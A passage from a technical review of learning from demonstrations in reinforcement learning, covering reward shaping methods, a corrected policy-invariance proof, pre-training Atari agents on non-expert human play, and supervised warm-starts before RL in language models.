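Shaping matched or beat the other methods with all four demonstrators, both on average during training and at the end. The human scored second best but produced the worst decision tree, while the hand-written program produced the best one. As in Keepaway, the demonstrator's score was a poor predictor of how useful the demonstration would be. Shaping doesn't have to summarise the play, which probably explains much of its advantage when the demonstration is a single inconsistent game.

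A bad demonstration also can't hold the agent back for long. The potential is never more than 1, and the learning rate in Mario was 0.01. If the agent learned from raw points, a single death (−512 points) would lower the Q-value of the last action by about 5, outweighing the demonstrator's preference.

The comparison is less favourable to HAT than it could have been, because Brys and colleagues ran a value-based form of it, while Taylor and colleagues had preferred policy reuse. Brys and colleagues started the Q-value of the classifier's recommended action at 1 and the others at 0, and left out the initial period in which the agent must follow the classifier. They also set σ by hand after preliminary experiments, at 0.2 for Cart Pole and 0.5 for Mario, and they acknowledge that the method needs tuning for each task.

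A companion paper, *Policy Transfer using Reward Shaping* (Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2015), does compare shaping with policy reuse, though it uses a more elaborate kind of shaping and takes advice from a trained agent instead of a recording. In a version of Cart Pole with a heavy pole, shaping learned much better than policy reuse when the advice came from an agent with only 25 episodes of training. When that agent had trained for 100 episodes, policy reuse started far ahead and shaping took about 600 episodes to catch up. In Mario, policy reuse again started ahead with the better-trained adviser, but shaping ended higher. So it seems that shaping tolerates bad advice better, while policy reuse benefits more from good advice early on. The 2015 results with recordings might have been closer if HAT had used policy reuse.

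### Inferring what the demonstrator wanted

The Gaussian potential treats each recorded step separately, so when several demonstrations conflict, it rewards them all. Suay and colleagues instead used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function that would explain the demonstrator's behaviour. Their version gives each feature of the state a weight:

$$R_{\text{IRL}}(s) = \sum_i w_i f_i(s)$$

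The algorithm looks for weights that give high scores to states like those in the demonstrations. It needs only the states, not the actions. In *Reward Shaping by Demonstration*, an earlier and smaller study on three simple control tasks, Suay, Brys and colleagues (2015) found that the Gaussian potential speeds up learning by capturing local information, while an inferred reward can be more resilient to bad demonstrations.

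Suay and colleagues tried two ways of using the inferred reward in 2016. Static IRL Shaping (SIS) simply sets Φ(s) = R_IRL(s). This pays the agent for reaching a better state but pays little or nothing for moving between two equally good ones. Dynamic IRL Shaping (DIS) is meant to pay the inferred reward at every step. A second set of Q-values, learned alongside the first, serves as the potential. The agent trains these values on the negative of the inferred reward, with the error

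$$\delta = -R_{\text{IRL}} + \gamma\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a) = -R_{\text{IRL}} + F$$

As this error falls to zero during learning, F approaches R_IRL. The agent then receives the inferred reward, expressed as a difference between potentials.

They tested both methods in a maze, using ten recordings by Suay, and in the 27-variable version of Mario, using ten human recordings. In the maze, an agent loses 1 point per step, or 10 for hitting a wall. Each agent trained for 150 episodes in the maze and 20,000 in Mario. In the table, "Gaussian shaping" is the 2015 method, and HAT is again value-based.

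| Method | Maze: first episode | Maze: total reward (thousands) | Maze: episodes to pass the human | Mario: last episode | Mario: total reward (millions) | Mario: episodes to pass the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | −3,730 | −152 | 110 | 1,410 | 20.1 | 11,000 |
| SIS | −7,973 | −94 | 90 | 1,432 | 22.3 | 10,000 |
| DIS | −3,494 | −114 | 115 | 1,399 | 25.7 | 4,000 |
| HAT | −165 | −150 | 135 | 867 | 13.3 | never |
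| Gaussian shaping | −324 | −160 | 136 | 1,268 | 22.3 | 12,000 |

In the maze, the methods' ranking in the first episode was almost the reverse of their final ranking. HAT and Gaussian shaping began at about the human's level and then got worse, while SIS started worst but earned the highest total reward. Suay and colleagues attribute HAT's decline to the one-point penalty for each step, which soon makes the good actions the agent starts with look worse than untried ones. Over the whole run, Gaussian shaping collected significantly less reward than learning without demonstrations.

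DIS did best in Mario, averaging about 1,290 points per episode over all of training, compared with about 1,000 without demonstrations. It learned faster, but its final score was no better. Suay and colleagues emphasise that their agents outperformed the human, who averaged 1,224 points, but so did the agent without demonstrations. They also write that SIS earned significantly more in total than every method except DIS, but in their own test SIS and Gaussian shaping were practically equal (p = 0.98).

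They then cut the ten Mario recordings from 953 steps each to 500 and 100. DIS learned more slowly with less data but ended at about the same level.

### Why the dynamic guarantee fails

In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues claimed to prove that a potential learned during training leaves the best policy unchanged as long as the potential starts at zero. DIS and the policy-transfer method by Brys and colleagues both relied on this proof. In 2020, Behboudian and colleagues, including Taylor and Harutyunyan, showed that the claim is false.

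The original proof misidentified the term that remains after everything else in the sum cancels. It took the term to be Φ₀(s,a), the potential at the start of training, which vanishes if the potential is initialized to zero. That is correct only for the first state and action the agent ever visits. From any later time t, the remaining term is −Φₜ(s,a), the negative of the potential at that time, which is no longer zero.

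The result also makes sense intuitively, because the agent receives the advice as an ordinary bonus at every step once the potential has converged. Ng and colleagues had shown that an arbitrary bonus can change the best policy.

Behboudian and colleagues confirmed this in a grid of four squares, with advice that rewarded moves away from the goal. The agent never settled on the best route, even with more exploration. Adding the potential Φₜ back when choosing actions fixed this, but when the advice was good, the corrected agent learned more slowly than one without advice. The potential holds the negative of the advice's long-term value, so adding it back subtracts the advice just when it could help the agent choose an action. Because the potential is still changing, its latest value can even subtract more than the earlier rewards added.

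Their alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), doesn't alter the reward. The agent learns its ordinary Q-values and, separately, a value A(s,a) for how much advice reward it can expect in future. It then picks the action that maximises

$$Q(s,a) + \xi A(s,a)$$

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero. From then on, the agent follows its own Q-values, so bad advice can delay learning but can't determine the agent's final policy. PIES found the best route in the small grid despite the bad advice, and good advice sped up learning in a larger grid and in Cart Pole.

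PIES resembles HAT in that the advice affects the choice of actions and its influence fades on a schedule, which someone has to set. In the small grid, Behboudian and colleagues used C = 5 for bad advice and C = 50 for good advice, but a user could choose C this way only by knowing how good the advice was or by trying several values. They wrote the advice by hand, so the experiments don't show how well PIES would work with recorded human demonstrations.

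The correction removes the guarantee behind DIS, but not its measured gains in Mario. SIS is unaffected because its potential is fixed and depends only on the state. Gaussian shaping also keeps its guarantee if the agent adds Φ back or uses the potential only for starting values.

This difficulty remains for methods that adapt their shaping during training. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) reviewed such methods and found none that both chooses its extra reward by measured performance and exactly preserves the best policy, but sees no proof that doing both is impossible.

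### Recent shaping from demonstrations

*Learning from Expert Factors* (2025) builds on the similarity idea from 2015, using examples written by experts to guide a search for trading formulas. In robotics, recent potentials more often measure progress through the task. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) uses a learned progress score as the potential, which gives the robot frequent feedback without changing the best policy under a reward for success alone.

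In *Beyond Pixels*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) learn such a score from five demonstrations. Their system tracks points on the gripper and the objects in the video, and a language model writes a short program that turns the points' movements into a progress score. An optimiser then adjusts the numbers in the program so that, among other things, the score rises steadily during the demonstrations. The language model revises the program based on the results, and the cycle repeats.

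They found that the cancellation behind the guarantee can also erase credit for partial progress. A robot that lifts an object and drops it at the last moment ends with nearly the same total shaped reward as one that never touched it. To fix this, they record the highest milestone the robot has reached and give that record its own potential, which doesn't fall when the object does. They prove that the best policy stays the same, but the proof doesn't treat episodes that end as a separate case. If the milestone potential returns to zero at the end, as Müller and Kudenko require, the credit for partial progress still cancels. Otherwise, a failed attempt can keep some of its bonus.

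After 20 minutes of training with the method, a real robot arm succeeded in 20 of 20 attempts at both opening a box and inserting a peg. With a rival learned reward it succeeded 8 and 5 times, and with a reward for success alone it never did. Unscrewing a light bulb was harder. The robot succeeded in 9 of 20 attempts after an hour of training, but never with either alternative. Xu and colleagues also used 5 to 20 demonstrations per task to initialise the robot's policy, so the demonstrations helped in ways besides the learned reward. The same reward also worked on two unfamiliar boxes, which the robot opened in 18 and 17 of 20 attempts after 30 minutes of training on each.

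## Pre-training a neural network on non-expert play

In Keepaway and Mario, researchers chose the state variables, but an agent that plays from the screen gets raw pixels. In Taylor's Atari experiments, one input is usually the last four frames at 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 brightness values. No single value gives the position of a ball, so the agent has to learn features (patterns of pixels that correspond to things like a ball or a paddle) as well as a policy, both from only the score.

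Taylor's group worked with two deep RL algorithms from Google DeepMind. DQN, short for deep Q-network, is Q-learning with a neural network that takes in the screen and outputs a Q-value for each action. It trains on random samples from a memory of past play. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reports that DQN beat earlier machine-learning methods in 43 of 49 Atari games, using the same settings for every game. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016) introduced A3C, which outputs a probability for each action and an estimate of the state's value. It makes an action more likely if the action turns out better than that estimate. A3C gets varied experience by running many copies of the game at once instead of storing past play.

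### Copying the weights of a classifier

Human play might supply the features. To predict which key a person pressed, a network has to pick out some of the objects on the screen, even if the person plays badly. The method that de la Cruz, Du and Taylor (2017), in *Pre-training Neural Networks with Human Demonstrations for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built on this idea has five steps:

1. A person plays the game while the computer saves every fourth frame and the action the person took.
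2. A network with the same hidden layers as the RL agent's learns to predict the action from the frames. Its error on an example is −log q, where q is the probability it gave to the person's action.
3. The RL network starts from this classifier's weights instead of random ones.
4. If the copy includes the output layer, the program divides that layer's weights by the largest output it produced during pre-training.
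5. Ordinary RL begins, with no further training to predict the person's actions.

Without the division, the outputs "tend to explode". Only the differences between outputs matter to a classifier, so it can keep reducing its error by making them larger. DQN, however, uses the same outputs as expected reward. Dividing them all by the same number makes them smaller without changing the order of the actions.

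The rescaled outputs are still not real estimates of future reward. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, dealt with this in a method called DQfD. It pre-trains the network with Q-learning on the rewards in the recording and, at the same time, pushes the demonstrator's action a_E above the others with the loss

$$J_E(Q) = \max_a\,[\,Q(s,a) + \ell(a_E,a)\,] - Q(s,a_E)$$

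Here ℓ is 0 for the demonstrator's action and 0.8 for any other. If the demonstrator's action has a Q-value of 2.0 and the only alternative has 1.5, the loss is (1.5 + 0.8) − 2.0 = 0.3. It reaches zero once the gap between the two Q-values is at least 0.8. DQfD also keeps the demonstrations in memory permanently and continues to imitate them during RL, whereas de la Cruz and colleagues want the learned features and let RL overwrite the behaviour.

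DQfD outperformed a similar agent without demonstrations on 41 of 42 Atari games over the first million steps, and that agent needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. Hester and colleagues, who cite HAT and its shaping successors as related work, warn that pre-training alone on a small recording gives less benefit and can do harm. But none of the three rival methods they tested used a classifier's weights as the starting point for RL, so their results do not establish how well that simpler method works.

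### Pong, Freeway and Beamrider

In the 2017 study, a non-expert played five rounds each of Pong, Freeway and Beamrider, with at most five minutes per round. This gave 10,000 to 11,000 frames per game. The person's Pong scores ranged from −10 to 5, where a perfect score is 21. Pre-training used 150,000 batches of 32 frames, so the network trained on each frame more than 400 times. It practically memorised the recording, and its error fell almost to zero.

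On average over four trials, pre-training sped up learning in five of the six combinations of game and algorithm. DQN improved in all three games, though the gain in Beamrider was not statistically significant. A3C improved greatly in Pong and somewhat in Beamrider, but not in Freeway.

The DQN results combine the effects of two changes, because de la Cruz and colleagues both copied a classifier's weights into the network and put the demonstrations into DQN's memory, which normally starts with 50,000 frames of random play. They also tried training DQN on the stored demonstrations without first copying the weights. That helped a little in Beamrider but not in Pong or Freeway, so the classifier probably accounts for most of the gain. A3C has no such memory, so its results are easier to interpret.

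In Freeway, the player scores only by crossing a busy road. A3C hardly ever succeeds, averaging 0.1 points in the original experiments by Mnih and colleagues, compared with 25.8 for DQN. Better features can't help an agent that almost never receives a reward. The A3C agents in the 2017 study received only the classifier's hidden layers, so they did not inherit the demonstrator's habit of walking across, which might have been what they needed. De la Cruz and colleagues suggest that the classifier could also advise the agent during RL, as in CHAT.

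Three further tests looked at which parts of the method matter:

- **Random demonstrations.** In Pong, DQN learned more slowly after pre-training on random play than with no pre-training, though it still seemed to reach a similar policy in the end.
- **No output layer.** When DQN received only the hidden layers in Pong, it lost its jumpstart but took no longer to converge.
- **A single game.** A3C still learned faster after pre-training on one five-minute round, about 2,250 frames. In Beamrider, one round was as good as all five.

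De la Cruz and colleagues conclude from the random demonstrations that the demonstrator needs some competence. I would be more cautious, 

because random play is also unpredictable, and a network can only memorise it. Someone who always moved the paddle away from the ball would play terribly, but predicting those moves would still require finding the ball. A recording of consistently bad play would separate skill from predictability.

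The test without the output layer supports the idea that features matter more than the copied policy, at least in Pong. De la Cruz and colleagues also measured how far RL moved the weights from their starting values. In the third layer of the Pong network, the mean squared change was about 22 times smaller with pre-training than with a random start. In Beamrider, where pre-training helped less, it was three times smaller.

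Pre-training may also reduce the need for random exploration. DQN normally begins by choosing every action at random and lowers the share of random actions over a million steps, so at first it makes little use of a pre-trained policy. When de la Cruz and colleagues combined both kinds of pre-training and started with only 10% random actions, DQN did about as well as with the classifier's weights alone, and better in Freeway. This would matter most for a physical robot, which can't safely take so many random actions.

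### Six games with A3C

In *Pre-training with non-expert human demonstration for deep reinforcement learning* (2019), de la Cruz, Du and Taylor extended the test to six Atari games, using A3C and running four trials per condition. The recordings contained 10,190 to 21,674 frames per game. This time the A3C agent also received the classifier's output layer, and only the layer that estimates the state's value started from random weights.

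They also changed how the agent handles rewards. A3C normally clips every reward to between −1 and 1, so in MsPacman a dot worth 10 points counts as much as a cherry worth 100. The alternative keeps the raw rewards but compresses the agent's estimates of total future reward with the function

$$h(z) = \operatorname{sign}(z)\left(\sqrt{|z|+1}-1\right) + 0.01z$$

A total of 10 becomes about 2.4 and a total of 100 about 10, so the larger one still counts for more. The headline result, a 67% rise in total reward in MsPacman, compares an agent that has both pre-training and this rescaling with an agent that has neither. The totals in the paper allow a fairer comparison:

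| Game | Rescaling alone | Pre-training alone | Both together | Pre-training's effect when both agents use rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | +19% | −18% | +15% | −3% |
| Breakout | 0% | +11% | +8% | +8% |
| MsPacman | +3% | +33% | +67% | +62% |
| NameThisGame | +7% | +1% | +16% | +8% |
| Pong | −24% | +20% | +18% | +55% |
| SpaceInvaders | +9% | +15% | +21% | +11% |

Most of the MsPacman gain remains after accounting for rescaling, which alone adds only 3%. Pre-training also helped about twice as much with rescaling as without it. De la Cruz and colleagues offer a plausible reason. People chase edible ghosts because they are worth a lot, but an agent with clipped rewards gets no more for a ghost than for a dot.

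The 55% gain in Pong overstates the benefit of pre-training. Pong's rewards are already 1 or −1, so rescaling only shrinks them and slows the agent down, and pre-training mostly makes up for that slowdown. Every version ended at about 20 points out of 21. In Asterix, the 3% loss is much smaller than the variation between runs, and the pre-trained agent finished higher, at 8,566 points compared with 7,346. The 18% loss with clipped rewards is harder to dismiss. Pre-training on non-expert play therefore helped a lot in MsPacman, sped up learning in Pong, gave modest gains in three games and may have hurt in Asterix.

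De la Cruz and colleagues then copied only some of the layers. In Pong, copying more layers worked better. In Breakout and SpaceInvaders, the number of layers copied made no clear difference. Copying only the first layer was the worst choice in MsPacman and the best in NameThisGame. Copying all the layers was the safest choice overall, but the results don't show a general rule about which layers hold the useful knowledge.

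### From the paddle to the ball

To see what the networks had learned, de la Cruz and colleagues made heat maps of the parts of the screen that most influenced the choice of action. They fed the same frames to an untrained network, a pre-trained one and the final RL agent. In Pong and Breakout, the untrained network's maps showed broad regions with no obvious connection to play. The pre-trained network's maps were hottest around the paddles. In the final agent's maps, the hottest areas followed the ball, although in Pong the paddles still showed up faintly.

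Pressing a key moves the paddle, so the paddle is the best clue to the person's action. Because the input covers four frames, a paddle that is already moving up also suggests that the person is still holding the key. The classifier could therefore predict many actions without finding the ball. It would then play poorly, but RL would still have less to learn if it started from a network that already locates the paddle.

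The heat maps are at best suggestive evidence. Standard Grad-CAM, the technique behind them, gave no interpretable picture for A3C, so de la Cruz and colleagues modified it until it did. The maps also don't show that finding the paddle early made learning faster.

### Adding rewards to pre-training

A classifier treats every action in the recording as correct, including the mistakes. In a follow-up, *Jointly Pre-training with Supervised, Autoencoder, and Value Losses for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), de la Cruz, Du and Taylor also trained the network to predict the reward G that the person went on to collect. They weighted the imitation of each action by how far G exceeded the network's prediction V, and gave it no weight if G was lower. If V is 30, an action followed by a reward of 50 gets a weight of 20, and one followed by 20 gets none. Unlike CHAT's confidence check, this can in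 principle filter out a consistent bad habit. In another version, the network also had to reconstruct the input image, to encourage it to learn features that don't depend on the person's actions.

The RL stage used A3C with rescaled rewards and a memory from which the agent imitated its own best play. In MsPacman, both new versions scored about 8,000 points, well above the score with plain supervised pre-training, so most of the gain seems to come from predicting reward rather than from reconstructing images. In Pong, the plain classifier learned fastest. These results are preliminary because they cover two games with three trials per condition.

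When de la Cruz and colleagues left out the output layers, performance fell in MsPacman but changed much less in Pong. The 2017 finding that the hidden layers provide most of the benefit therefore doesn't hold for every game. In MsPacman, the agent also benefited from starting with some of the person's behaviour.

### Supervised training before RL in 2025 and 2026

Training on demonstrations and then switching to RL is now a common way to build language models that reason step by step. The demonstrations are written solutions, and each action is the choice of the next token, which is a word or part of a word. This approach predates the Atari experiments. Hester and colleagues point out that the Go program AlphaGo learned from 30 million expert moves before it improved through RL.

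According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the developers of DeepSeek-R1 found that RL alone trained slowly and produced badly formatted answers in a mixture of languages. Adding a supervised stage first, called a cold start, fixed these problems, and the combination became the dominant approach. The supervised stage can be very large, and *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes one of more than 290 billion tokens.

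The purpose of the demonstrations has also shifted. De la Cruz and colleagues used them mainly to teach the network features and considered the copied policy secondary. A modern language model has already learned its features from vast amounts of text, so demonstrations mainly give it a workable policy. *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026), about an agent that operates apps from screen images, describes the aim of its supervised stage as a stable initial policy that follows the required format for actions.

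Without such a policy, RL may have nothing to learn from, as with A3C in Freeway. In *Cell-o1* (2025), a language model for puzzles about single-cell biology made so many formatting and labelling errors that its rewards were zero or negative, and it stopped improving. Starting with supervised training solved the problem. In *Reason-to-Recommend* (2025), a recommendation model that began with supervised training started at a higher reward, and the version trained by RL alone never caught up. A supervised warm-up is not always enough, though. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) reports that RL alone improved reasoning but struggled with Sudoku, and that RL after a short warm-up on the model's own solutions struggled too.

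Poor demonstrations can still hurt a model's performance after RL. In *VideoAuto-R1* (2026), a model that answers questions about videos initially scored 66.0, 67.1 and 54.7 on three benchmarks. RL alone raised its scores to 66.1, 71.2 and 56.4. When supervised training on low-quality reasoning preceded RL, the model scored 61.7, 64.3 and 53.5, below its initial scores.

A good score after supervised training also doesn't reliably predict the score after RL, as *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) notes from earlier work. A large jumpstart in Keepaway was a similarly unreliable predictor. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that versions of a model from early in supervised training make better starting points for RL. De la Cruz and colleagues instead trained until the error was almost zero. Longer pre-training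 in 2017 further improved their results on Pong, but they changed the classifier's output layers at the same time.

Some researchers combine the stages, as DQfD partly did. *SRFT* (2025) trains on demonstrations and reward in a single stage and adjusts the balance between them according to the model's uncertainty. It remains unclear whether such mixtures are better. The same survey describes a 2026 re-examination that attributed some of the reported gains over the two-stage recipe to bugs in the training software. After the researchers fixed the bugs, plain supervised training followed by RL performed best.
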